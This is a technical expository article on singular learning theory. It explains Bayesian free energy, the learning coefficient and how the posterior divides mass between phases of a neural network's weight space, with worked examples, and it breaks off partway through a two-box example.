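# Local free energy and internal model selection: how the Bayesian posterior chooses between regions of one neural network

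## The posterior over a network's weights, its free energy and the learning coefficient

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Ordinary training searches for one good setting of the weights, while Bayesian learning maintains a probability distribution over all settings. It starts from a prior distribution, multiplies the prior probability of each setting by the probability that setting gives to the data, and rescales the result so that the total is one. The rescaled distribution is the posterior.

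A network can usually fit the same data in several ways, and the weights that fit in one way can lie far from the weights that fit in another. The posterior therefore divides its probability among regions of weight space. A region's share depends on how well its best weights fit the data and on the volume of nearby weights that fit almost as well. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe began to develop at the Tokyo Institute of Technology in the late 1990s, quantifies this volume.

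### Two losses, a posterior and a free energy

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $p(x|w)$, one for each weight vector $w$ in a $d$-dimensional set $W$. Adding Gaussian noise to the output of a network that predicts a number from an input turns the network into such a model. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) gives this example for deep learning. If the noise level is fixed, minus the log-probability of a data point is its squared error, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. The data $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are independent draws from an unknown true distribution $q(x)$, which the model may or may not contain. The prior $\varphi(w)$ is a probability density over $W$, chosen before any data arrive.

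There are two losses to keep apart:

$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(X_i|w), \qquad L(w) = -\int q(x)\log p(x|w)\,dx.$$

The first is the empirical loss, the average over the observed data. The second is the population loss, its expected value under the true distribution. The population loss is at least the entropy of $q$, and equals it only at weights where $p(x|w)$ and $q(x)$ coincide. Let $w_0$ be a weight vector that minimises $L$. There may be many such vectors.

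Bayes' rule gives the posterior density

$$p(w|X_1,\dots,X_n) = \frac{\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}}{Z_n}, \qquad Z_n = \int_W \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw.$$

The $n$ in the exponent makes the posterior very sensitive to loss. With 1,000 data points and a flat prior, lowering the empirical loss by 0.01 multiplies the posterior density by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

The normalising constant $Z_n$ is the marginal likelihood, and the free energy is $F_n = -\log Z_n$. The term "free energy" comes from statistical mechanics, where the same integral appears with $nL_n(w)$ as the energy.

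A low free energy means, almost by definition, that the model and the prior together assigned the data a high probability. The integral $Z_n$ averages, over the prior, the probability that each $w$ assigns to the whole sample. Watanabe notes that $Z_n$ is a probability density as a function of the data set, so it integrates to one over all possible samples. A model flexible enough to fit anything has to spread this probability over many possible samples, so little of it falls on the one observed.

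The free energy can also be computed one data point at a time. The ratio $Z_{n+1}/Z_n$ is the probability that the posterior after $n$ points assigns to the next one, so $F_n$ is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of $n$ successive predictions, each made from the posterior given the points before it. Because this sum includes the poor early predictions, the free energy measures something slightly different from how well the model predicts the next point. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, warns that the model and prior with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalisation loss.

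A third way of writing the same quantity is the most useful for what follows. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and averaging over the posterior gives, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out,

$$F_n = \mathbb{E}_{\text{posterior}}[\,nL_n(w)\,] + \mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions, which is zero only when they agree. The first term measures misfit, and the second measures how far the data have moved the posterior from the prior. If the posterior is roughly the prior restricted to a small set of weights, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the prior probability of that set. A solution whose weights must be specified very precisely occupies a tiny set, so its second term is large.

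### Regular and singular models

How small the set becomes depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum. Classical statistics handles regular models, for which this shape is simple. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how fast the distribution changes as the weights move in each direction. If the model contains the true distribution, the Fisher information matrix at the true weights equals the Hessian of $L$, the matrix of second derivatives.

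In a regular model the minimum is a single point at the bottom of a bowl. As $n$ grows, the posterior shrinks towards that point and approaches a Gaussian, so the integral for $Z_n$ can be approximated by replacing the log-likelihood with its second-order expansion. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, shows that the Gaussian integral contributes a factor $(2\pi/n)^{d/2}$ divided by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, and that minus the logarithm of this factor is $\frac{d}{2}\log n$ plus a constant. Geometrically, the posterior occupies a $d$-dimensional ball with a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$, which has prior probability of order $n^{-d/2}$. Each parameter therefore adds $\frac{1}{2}\log n$ to $-\log Z_n$, regardless of what it does in the model. This is the penalty in Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds $\frac{d}{2}\log n$ to $n$ times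 the lowest empirical loss.

We can test the approximation on a coin. Let $w$ be the chance of heads, with a uniform prior, so $d = 1$. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the marginal likelihood of the sequence is exactly 1/1320, and the free energy exceeds the minimum of $nL_n$ by 1.08, compared with $\frac{1}{2}\log 10 \approx 1.15$. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the excess is 2.17, compared with $\frac{1}{2}\log 100 \approx 2.30$. As $n$ grows with the same share of heads, the difference approaches about 0.14, a constant that depends on the prior and the curvature.

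Neural networks are not regular. One example is the network $f(x) = a_1\tanh(b_1x) + a_2\tanh(b_2x)$, which has one input, two hidden units and no biases, when the true function is zero. If $a_1 = 0$, the value of $b_1$ makes no difference to the output. The units can also cancel each other, as when $b_1 = b_2$ and $a_1 = -a_2$. The weights that reproduce the true function exactly fill six two-dimensional planes in the four-dimensional weight space, and all six cross at the origin. No Gaussian resembles a posterior spread along these planes, and the Hessian is not invertible anywhere on them, so the second-order expansion fails.

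A model is singular, meaning not regular, if different weights can give the same distribution or if its Fisher information matrix is not invertible. Watanabe lists neural networks, normal mixtures and hidden Markov models as examples, and remarks that any model with hierarchical layers or hidden variables is singular. Neural networks are therefore typically singular, and the count $d/2$ needs a replacement for them.

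### The learning coefficient as a volume

The replacement comes from asking directly how much of the prior lies near the optimum. Write $K(w) = L(w) - L(w_0)$ for the excess loss, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior volume of the weights within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss, that is, the prior probability of the set where $K(w) \le \varepsilon$. For an analytic $K$ (one that equals its Taylor series near every point) and a smooth positive prior, this volume shrinks in a standard way as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero:

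$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is a positive rational number called the learning coefficient, or the real log canonical threshold in algebraic geometry. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number between 1 and $d$, and it contributes only a logarithmic correction. When $m = 1$, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so if $\lambda$ is small, the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens.

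Three small cases show what $\lambda$ responds to. In each of them the prior is uniform, with every weight between −1 and 1.

- $K = w^2$, one weight. The near-optimal set is the interval $|w| \le \varepsilon^{1/2}$, with prior volume $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. So $\lambda = 1/2$, which is $d/2$. This is the regular case.
- $K = w^4$, one weight. Now the interval is $|w| \le \varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. The optimum is still a single point, but the second derivative there is zero and the floor of the valley is flatter. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ this set holds 10 per cent of the prior, against 1 per cent for $w^2$.
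- $K = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, in a model with three weights. The third weight does nothing. The near-optimal set is a cylinder, a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$ times a length of 2, with prior volume $\pi\varepsilon/4$. So $\lambda = 1$, although $d/2 = 3/2$.

The third case is an instance of a general rule. If the loss is quadratic in $k$ coordinates and flat in the others, $\lambda = k/2$. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, proves that networks with polynomial activation functions follow this rule at a typical function they can represent.

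Steepness, by contrast, does not change $\lambda$. Replacing $w^2$ by $100w^2$ makes the interval ten times shorter at every tolerance, which changes only the constant $c$. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) write that degeneracy, rather than the curvature measured by the Hessian, makes the leading contribution to how far a network can be compressed.

Under a positive prior, $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$. An analytic excess loss rises at most quadratically near an interior optimum, so the near-optimal set contains a ball with radius proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. In networks, $\lambda$ is often far below this bound. For the two-unit tanh network with a zero target, Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* gives $\lambda = 2/3$, while $d/2 = 2$. His 2012 paper gives $\lambda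 = 3/4$ for a three-parameter network with excess loss $(ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4$, while $d/2 = 3/2$.

The value 3/4 is not obvious from that polynomial. Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolution of singularities guarantees a change of coordinates that turns any such $K$ into a product of even powers. One can read $\lambda$ directly from that form, so it is computable in principle.

### From volume to the log n penalty

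It remains to connect the volume with the free energy. Pull the loss at the optimum out of the integral:

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) - \log\int_W \varphi(w)\,e^{-n(L_n(w)-L_n(w_0))}\,dw.$$

If we ignore sampling noise, we can replace the difference of empirical losses in the exponent with $K(w)$. The factor $e^{-nK(w)}$ is close to one where $K(w)$ is much smaller than $1/n$, and close to zero where $K(w)$ is much larger. The integral is therefore, to within a constant factor, the prior volume $V(1/n)$ of the weights with excess loss below $1/n$. This volume scales as $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$, so its negative logarithm is $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant.

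We can check this for the three small cases by computing the integral almost exactly. The table uses $n = 10{,}000$ and omits sampling noise.

| Excess loss | Number of weights | $\lambda$ | $\lambda\log n$ | Minus log of the integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 4.61 | 4.73 |
| $w^4$ | 1 | 1/4 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 3 | 1 | 9.21 | 9.45 |

The leftovers, between 0.1 and 0.25, stay put as $n$ grows.

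Urdshals and colleagues use coding theory to explain why the tolerance should be of order $1/n$. Suppose a sender transmits the data by first naming a distribution from the model and then encoding the data with it. Naming a distribution to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ takes a message of length $-\log V(\varepsilon)$, up to a constant, because the code gives shorter names to distributions that fill more of weight space. A larger tolerance shortens the name but makes the encoded data longer by about $n\varepsilon$, which stays bounded when $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/n$. A smaller tolerance would separate weights that cannot be distinguished using $n$ data points, since even the best-fitting distribution differs from the truth by a divergence of order $1/n$. The total excess length is $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ plus a bounded term, the same expression as before.

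Under suitable conditions, sampling noise does not change the coefficient of $\log n$ in the free energy. The noise shifts the exponent at $w$ by a random amount of order $\sqrt{nK(w)}$. For the weights that contribute most to the marginal likelihood, $nK(w)$ is of order one, so the noise changes only the constant term.

### Watanabe's formula

The full statement is

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + C_n + O_p(1), \qquad C_n = \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n.$$

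Here $C_n$ is the complexity penalty, and $O_p(1)$ is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. In a regular model, $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, so $C_n$ reduces to the BIC penalty. The remainder does not vanish. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* writes it as $o_p(1)$, a term that tends to zero, but Watanabe's 2022 review gives it explicitly as a random quantity that converges in distribution. This hardly matters for a single model, but it matters a good deal when two free energies are close together.

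The theorem rests on conditions that Watanabe sets out in the 2012 paper. In words:

- The set of weights is compact, so no weight can run off to infinity. A Gaussian prior over all real numbers needs cutting off somewhere before the theorem applies as stated.
- The log-likelihood is an analytic function of the weights. A network with tanh units and Gaussian noise meets this condition. A ReLU unit, which outputs the larger of its input and zero, has a kink and does not meet it without further argument.
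- The prior is smooth, and positive at the optimum. The theorem itself tolerates a prior with zeros there, but they raise $\lambda$. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "uninformative" choice, is zero at the singularities and pushes $\lambda$ up to at least $d/2$.
- Near the optimum, the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between $w_0$ and $w$ stays within a constant multiple of its mean $K(w)$, which holds automatically if the model contains the truth.

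The result took about ten years to reach this form. In *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, Watanabe (1999) used Sato's b-function, a tool from algebraic analysis, to prove that the free energy grows as $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant. His early theorems concern the free energy averaged over data sets, with the loss at the optimum subtracted, and assume a model that contains the truth. *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, a conference paper that followed, stressed the role of the prior, because the free energy of a singular model is far smaller than BIC suggests if the prior is positive. The journal version is *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001). Watanabe's 2009 book established the formula for the free energy of an actual random sample, and later work such as *On the overestimation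 of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) credits the book for it. A 2010 paper extended the formula to models that do not contain the truth, provided the variance condition still holds.

The formula describes one integral over all of weight space, and its $\lambda$ is the smallest coefficient at any point of the optimal set. In the tanh network, near a typical point where both outgoing weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ are zero, the loss is quadratic in two directions and flat in the other two, so the coefficient there is 1. Near the origin, where the six planes cross, the coefficient is 2/3, and this smaller value enters $F_n$.

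## What counts as a phase

Watanabe's formula gives a single value for all of weight space. To compare different kinds of solution inside one network, we have to divide that space into regions and apply the formula to each. The boundaries are partly our choice, but some choices make the formula useless.

### Smaller networks inside a larger one

Watanabe explains in *Phase Transition in Machine Learning* that the parameter space of a deep network contains many smaller models, and that weights that amount to a smaller model are a singularity of the larger one.

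The simplest case is a single hidden unit, $a\tanh(bx)$. Its output is zero for every input if $a = 0$ or $b = 0$. The model with no hidden unit therefore appears in the $(a,b)$ plane as two lines that cross at the origin. The Fisher information matrix is not invertible anywhere on these lines, and at the origin all its entries are zero.

All this depends only on the model, but the loss $L$ also depends on the true function. A critical set is a connected set of weights on which $L$ is constant and its gradient is zero. If the true function is zero, every point of the cross minimises the loss, so the cross is a single critical set.

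Suppose instead that the true function is $\tanh(x)$. The loss is still constant along the cross, because the network computes the same function everywhere on it. But the origin is now the only point on the cross where the gradient vanishes. At $a = 0$, $b = 1$, for example, raising $a$ slightly lowers the loss. The critical sets now include the exact solutions $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the origin, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. So a singular point of the model can be a minimum of the loss, a saddle, or not a critical point at all.

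A phase is a region of parameter space in which one critical set, or a family of symmetric copies of one, determines the posterior mass. Terminology varies, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls the regions where posterior mass concentrates "internal models".

### Three ways to divide the posterior

The plainest division is a hard partition. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, a study of how the effect of training examples changes during training, cut the parameter space into disjoint cells $W_1, W_2, \dots$ that together cover it. The marginal likelihood is then a sum with one term for each cell:

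$$Z_n = \sum_i Z_n(W_i), \qquad Z_n(W_i) = \int_{W_i}\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw.$$

The ratio $Z_n(W_i)/Z_n$ is the posterior probability of the cell $W_i$, and $-\log Z_n(W_i)$ is the cell's local free energy. Each weight vector lies in exactly one cell, so the fraction of posterior samples that fall in a cell estimates its ratio.

Watanabe divides the prior rather than the space. He writes $\varphi(w) = \sum_k \varphi_k(w)$, where each piece is non-negative, infinitely differentiable and zero outside a bounded set. This is usually called a partition of unity, because the ratios $\varphi_k/\varphi$ add up to one at every weight. Where two pieces overlap, a weight might count 70 per cent towards one and 30 per cent towards the other. The marginal likelihood again splits into a sum, and each piece's share of it is the posterior average of $\varphi_k/\varphi$. The technical advantage is that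 each piece is smooth, as the free energy theorem assumes, whereas a hard boundary would make the prior drop abruptly to zero.

Watanabe takes $w_k$ to be the lowest-loss point in the support of $\varphi_k$. This point may lie at the edge, where smoothness makes that piece of the prior fade out. If the piece fades like $e^{-1/x}$ at distance $x$ from the edge while the loss rises like $x$, the piece contributes $\int e^{-nx-1/x}\,dx$. This shrinks roughly as $e^{-2\sqrt n}$, faster than any power of $n$, so no $\lambda\log n$ term can describe it. The formula therefore requires the lowest-loss point to lie well inside the piece.

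Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) build this requirement into their definition in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They take a finite collection of regions $W_\alpha$ whose interiors together cover the parameter space. Each region is compact and semi-analytic, meaning roughly that it can be described by finitely many equations and inequalities between analytic functions. Each has an interior point $w_\alpha^*$ that minimises $L$ over the region. The variance condition from Watanabe's theorem must hold within each region. Because the regions overlap, Chen and colleagues use a partition of unity to avoid counting weights twice. They call these regions phases "rather loosely".

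They rescale each piece of the prior so that it integrates to one, and carry the logarithm of its original mass as a separate term. The local free energy of Lee and colleagues includes that mass, as does the one used here. Both conventions give the same result for the competition between phases, provided the separate term is kept.

If the loss is high wherever two regions meet, the three divisions give each region almost the same posterior mass, because almost no posterior probability lies where they differ. Hard cells are then convenient for counting samples, and smooth pieces for proofs.

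### Basins, functions and loss levels

A basin and a phase can differ, although people often use the words interchangeably. The basin of a minimum is the set of starting weights from which gradient descent ends at that minimum. Basins could serve as the cells of a hard partition, each with a definite posterior mass. That mass would not determine where training ends, which depends on where it starts. In the one-unit network with target $\tanh(x)$, a run that starts close to $(-1,-1)$ stays there regardless of how the posterior mass is divided between the basins.

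Chen and colleagues make the same distinction for transitions. As $n$ grows, the posterior can move between phases that are far apart or separated by a high barrier, but a training run may never make that move. They observed one shift in the posterior that none of their training runs showed. Levine lists as a central open question whether the geometry behind the Bayesian theory also predicts the solutions gradient descent selects. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise treats the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and its link to stages of training as a conjecture.

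Some researchers nonetheless apply the vocabulary to training. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint (a saved set of weights from a training run) as an internal model. This use is looser because a checkpoint from mid-training need not lie near any critical set.

A phase is also different from a function. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are separate points that compute the same function, and a phase of positive volume usually contains many slightly different functions. Merging all weights that give the same distribution into a single point would probably not give a cleaner definition of phases, because the merged space generally has infinite dimension around a point that was a singularity. Watanabe considers this merging for a different problem, interpreting individual weights, and finds that it does not help.

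A loss value does not identify a phase either. Two distant critical sets can have exactly the same loss, in which case the posterior's preference between them depends on their complexity. A set of weights with equal loss can also include many points that are not critical. For example, when the target is $\tanh(x)$, most points on the cross are not critical.

### Moving a wall

The three-weight example from the previous section can show how much the result depends on where the region's boundaries are drawn. Its excess loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the third weight has no effect on the loss, and the prior is uniform on the cube from −1 to 1. At $n = 10{,}000$, minus the logarithm of the integral over the whole cube is 9.45, of which $\lambda\log n$ accounts for 9.21.

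First, we move the two walls that face the $w_1$ direction inwards from ±1 to ±0.1. The excess loss on the new walls is at least 0.01, so at $n = 10{,}000$ the posterior density there is at most $e^{-100}$ times its peak, and the change in the integral is negligible. At $n = 100$ the factor is only $e^{-1}$, and the same move cuts off 16 per cent of the mass and adds 0.17 to the local free energy. The position of a wall has little effect on the local free energy if $n$ times the excess loss along the wall is large.

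If we cut the region at $w_3 = 0$, through the critical set itself, and keep the half with positive $w_3$, the integral halves at every $n$, so the local free energy rises by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, to 10.14. The lowest loss is still zero and $\lambda$ is still 1, so only the constant term changes.

More generally, moving a wall leaves the lowest loss and $\lambda$ unchanged as long as the region's interior still contains a minimiser with the smallest coefficient. If only minimisers with larger coefficients remain, the lowest loss stays the same but $\lambda$ increases. For example, in the two-unit tanh network with a zero target, a region that contains the origin has coefficient 2/3, while a region whose only optimal weights are ones at which two weights are irrelevant has coefficient 1.

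### Saddles

The requirement of an interior minimiser excludes saddles, and it is worth seeing what goes wrong without it. Let the loss near a saddle be $x^2 - y^2$, measured from its value at the saddle, and take a square cell that extends a distance $r$ in each direction. The lowest loss in the cell is $-r^2$, at the middle of the two edges $y = \pm r$. With a flat prior, minus the logarithm of the integral over the cell is approximately

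$$-nr^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}\log n + \text{constant}$$

once $nr^2$ is large.

The leading term and the coefficient of $\log n$ both describe the wall rather than the saddle. At $n = 10{,}000$, the leading term is −100 with the wall at $r = 0.1$ and −400 with it at $r = 0.2$. The coefficient of $\log n$ is 3/2 because the loss at the wall rises quadratically in one direction, which contributes 1/2, and linearly in the other, which contributes 1. This exceeds $d/2 = 1$, which is possible because the bound $\lambda \le d/2$ assumes an interior optimum.

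A cell that shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ avoids the trouble. The loss varies across it by only about $1/n$, and its local free energy is $n$ times the loss at the saddle plus $\log n$ plus a constant. But such a cell is a different region at every $n$, and some weights just outside it have lower loss.

The exclusion matters because smaller models often appear as saddles, as the origin does for the target $\tanh(x)$. Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity, are another example. Chen and colleagues cite results that, under some hypotheses, every local minimum of such a network is global and every saddle has a direction of negative curvature. Under those hypotheses, the strict definition leaves these networks with no phases whose loss is above the global minimum. Yet one would expect solutions that leave out part of the target to dominate when data are scarce.

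### A phase that exists only for a range of sample sizes

The smallest deep linear network shows how both can be true. It computes $abx$, and if the true function is $sx$, the excess loss, suitably scaled, is $(ab-s)^2$. The exact solutions form a hyperbola with two branches. The smaller model is the cross where $ab = 0$. The excess loss is $s^2$ everywhere on the cross, and its only critical point there is the saddle at the origin.

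Expanding $(ab - s)^2$ gives $a^2b^2 - 2s\,ab + s^2$. The constant $s^2$ has no effect on the posterior. Under the simpler loss $a^2b^2$, typical posterior weights have a product $ab$ of order $n^{-1/2}$, so $n$ times the middle term is of order $s\sqrt n$. This is small until $n$ approaches the order of $1/s^2$. With $s = 0.05$, the middle term starts to matter around $n = 400$.

Computing the integrals shows how gradual it is. The values in the table are calculated with a uniform prior on both weights between −1 and 1, and without sampling noise. The third column gives the share of the posterior in which $ab$ has the wrong sign. For the loss $a^2b^2$, that share is 50 per cent at every $n$.

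| $n$ | Density at the origin relative to the peak | Posterior share with $ab < 0$ | Free energy minus that for $a^2b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.94 | 40% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 29% | 0.07 |
| 400 | 0.37 | 11% | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-11}$ | practically 0 | 0.62 |

At $n = 25$ the posterior spreads along the whole cross, much as it would if the true function were zero. At $n = 10{,}000$ the cross has lost its mass, and the two branches of the hyperbola are separate regions with a barrier between them. The posterior changes gradually between these sample sizes. The two losses also have the same $\lambda$, 1/2, although the multiplicity $m$ is 2 for $a^2b^2$ and 1 for $(ab-s)^2$.

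One can still call the neighbourhood of the cross a phase for $n$ well below 400, provided one states that range. "Phase" then means a region where the posterior mass follows the critical set of a simpler loss, which differs from the true loss by too little to detect with $n$ data points. The strict definition applies as $n$ grows without limit, and this phase no longer exists in that limit.

Claims about real networks always concern finite $n$. Watanabe remarks that for a deep network, even a huge sample is far smaller than infinity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a "fundamental tension" between using a formula for large $n$ and comparing phases at a particular $n$, and they justify their regions only for the sample sizes they study.

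### Losses with kinks

The theorem also assumes an analytic loss, and ReLU units can break that assumption at the centre of a phase. An example is $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, with inputs between 0 and 1 and a true function equal to zero. Every $w \le 0$ reproduces the true function exactly. If the prior is uniform between −1 and 1, these values make up half of it, so the near-optimal volume tends to 1/2 rather than to zero, and the exponent is $\lambda = 0$. For $w > 0$ the loss rises quadratically, which alone would give $\lambda = 1/2$. The loss is not analytic at $w = 0$, because an analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere.

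In this example, the volume of near-optimal weights and the posterior mass of any region are well defined. But a coefficient computed from the loss formula for one side of a kink may be wrong for the other side, and the theorem no longer guarantees the result.

Chen and colleagues encounter this problem in the toy model of superposition, a small ReLU autoencoder whose weight vectors form polygons at its critical points. The formula for its loss changes from one part of weight space to another. They show that the loss is analytic at the pentagons and hexagons that matter most in their experiments, and they derive exact coefficients there. At the squares, several of these parts meet and the loss is not analytic. For one version of the model they list four values for the square, from 4 to 5.5, and elsewhere they rely on numerical estimates. Theory can still handle some networks with kinks, since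 Watanabe's review counts deep convolutional ReLU networks among the models whose coefficients researchers have worked out.

### Who chooses the regions?

An analyst's choice of regions can affect which one has the most posterior mass. A region that covers all of weight space wins trivially, because it contains the whole posterior. Splitting a region can also reverse a ranking. If one phase has 60 per cent of the posterior and another has 40, dividing the first into two regions of 30 per cent each makes the second the largest.

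The posterior does not depend on how we divide it into regions. Once a region is specified, the model, the prior and the data determine its posterior mass. If that region has 60 per cent of the posterior, it has 60 per cent however the rest of the parameter space is divided. But calling it the most probable phase compares it with other phases, so anyone who makes that claim should list them.

The further claim that a particular critical set governs a region can be tested. Chen and colleagues sorted posterior samples by counting the corners of each polygon and the positive biases, then checked whether clusters of samples lay near the critical point thought to govern the region. The clusters did lie near it above $n = 400$. At smaller sample sizes, more posterior samples fell near the walls between regions or resembled no known critical point, and the authors warn against relying on the labels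 there.

The objection still holds when a valley of nearly equal loss connects one kind of solution to another. Any boundary between them has to cross the valley, so moving the boundary shifts posterior mass from one side to the other at any sample size. For a given boundary, each side still has a definite posterior mass, but nothing in the loss landscape determines where the boundary should go.

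## Deriving the local free energy and the selection rule

Once we have fixed the regions, Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior probability of each one as a ratio of two integrals. We then use Watanabe's formula to estimate these integrals for large $n$, and any error in the resulting rule comes from that estimate.

### Posterior shares

For $K$ phases, write $Z_k$ for the part of $Z_n$ that comes from phase $k$, and $F_k = -\log Z_k$ for its local free energy. The posterior probability of phase $k$ is

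$$P_k = \frac{Z_k}{Z_n} = \frac{e^{-F_k}}{\sum_j e^{-F_j}}.$$

The phase with the lowest local free energy therefore has the highest posterior probability at every sample size. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a ball around a single weight vector. The posterior concentrates near that vector when the ball's local free energy is low.

Only differences between local free energies affect the posterior odds between regions. A difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, and a difference of 10 means about 22,000 to 1. These differences are small compared with the free energies themselves, which typically grow in proportion to $n$.

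We can also bound the free energy of the whole network. The sum of the $Z_k$ is at least as large as its largest term and at most $K$ times as large. Taking minus the logarithm reverses the order:

$$\min_k F_k - \log K \;\le\; F_n \;\le\; \min_k F_k.$$

Watanabe uses this inequality to show that the network's free energy $F_n$ equals the smallest local free energy $F_k$, up to a constant. Rearranging the formula for $P_k$ gives $F_k - F_n = -\log P_k$, so $F_n$ is below the lowest $F_k$ by $-\log P_k$, where $P_k$ is that phase's posterior probability. This gap is close to zero when one phase has nearly all the posterior, and $\log 2$, about 0.69, when two phases share it equally.

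When $K$ is very large, the phase with the lowest local free energy may not have a majority of the posterior. Suppose one phase has a local free energy of 10 and a million others have 15 each. The first phase still has the largest share of any single phase, but that share is only about 0.015 per cent.

### Two conventions for the prior

The local free energy of Chen and colleagues, who rescale the prior within each phase, differs from $F_k$ by a constant. If $V_k$ is the prior mass of phase $k$ and $\bar F_k$ is its local free energy under the rescaled prior, then

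$$Z_k = V_k\,e^{-\bar F_k}, \qquad F_k = \bar F_k - \log V_k.$$

Ranking the phases by $\bar F_k$ alone amounts to giving every phase the same prior mass. The term $-\log V_k$ does not depend on $n$, so the choice of convention does not affect the loss or $\lambda_k$.

The rescaled version does give a second bound, which is useful when there are many phases. In this notation $Z_n$ is the average of the values $e^{-\bar F_k}$, weighted by prior mass. An average cannot exceed its largest member, and it is at least as large as any one of its weighted terms. If $k$ is the phase with the lowest $\bar F_k$, then

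$$\bar F_k \;\le\; F_n \;\le\; \bar F_k - \log V_k.$$

van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, state this bound for an average over separate models, and it holds for any data. The number of phases does not appear in it. If the phase in question has a quarter of the prior mass, $F_n$ is within $\log 4 \approx 1.4$ of its rescaled free energy, however finely we divide the rest of the space.

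### Inserting the large-sample formula

Now let $w_k$ be the lowest-loss point of phase $k$, and let $\lambda_k$ and $m_k$ be the learning coefficient and multiplicity of that phase. If each phase satisfies the conditions of Watanabe's theorem and has its minimiser in the interior, the theorem applies to each separately:

$$F_k = nL_n(w_k) + \lambda_k\log n - (m_k-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

Keeping the two fastest-growing terms gives the selection rule. The phase with the most posterior mass is approximately the one that minimises

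$$nL_k + \lambda_k\log n,$$

where $L_k$ is the loss at $w_k$. Watanabe uses the population loss here, which leaves out sampling noise.

For two phases A and B, the same substitution gives the posterior odds:

$$\frac{P_B}{P_A} = e^{F_A-F_B} \approx C\,e^{\,n(L_A-L_B)}\,n^{-(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)}.$$

The factor $C$ collects everything the two leading terms omit. Suppose B fits better but has the larger learning coefficient. The exponential factor then favours B and the power of $n$ favours A. Since an exponential eventually outgrows any power, B has most of the posterior once $n$ is large enough. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* writes the condition for B to lead, with $C$ set to one, as

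$$\frac{\log n}{n} < \frac{L_A-L_B}{\lambda_B-\lambda_A}.$$

The critical sample size is the $n$ at which the two sides are equal. The equation can have another solution between 1 and $e \approx 2.7$, but the formula has no meaning for such small $n$. If the loss gap is larger than $(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)/e$, the equation has no solution, and the rule favors B at every sample size.

How much $C$ can include depends on the remainder, which differs between published versions of the formula. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* gives a remainder of smaller order than $\log n$, which fixes the power of $n$ in the odds but allows corrections that grow more slowly than any positive power of $n$. *Influence Dynamics* gives a remainder of order $\log\log n$, so its odds are correct up to some power of $\log n$. When the multiplicity is written separately, as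 above, the remaining error in the odds is a random factor that is bounded away from zero and infinity with high probability.

Even a bounded factor can matter in practice. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) uses these odds to compare Turing machines that solve the same task, each represented as a point in a parameter space. It warns that lower-order terms may be significant in this comparison, and treats the learning coefficient as a starting point for the theory.

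### Two boxes

A small example shows how far the two leading terms can be from the exact answer. The model has three weights, and its parameter space consists of two separate unit cubes. Each cube has half of the prior mass, spread uniformly. We measure the weights in each cube from its centre and ignore sampling noise.

- In box A the loss is $0.02 + w_1^2$. Two of the weights have no effect, and the best fit misses the truth by 0.02. Here $\lambda_A = 1/2$.
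- In box B the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2$. All three weights matter and the best fit is exact. Here $\lambda_B = 3/2$.

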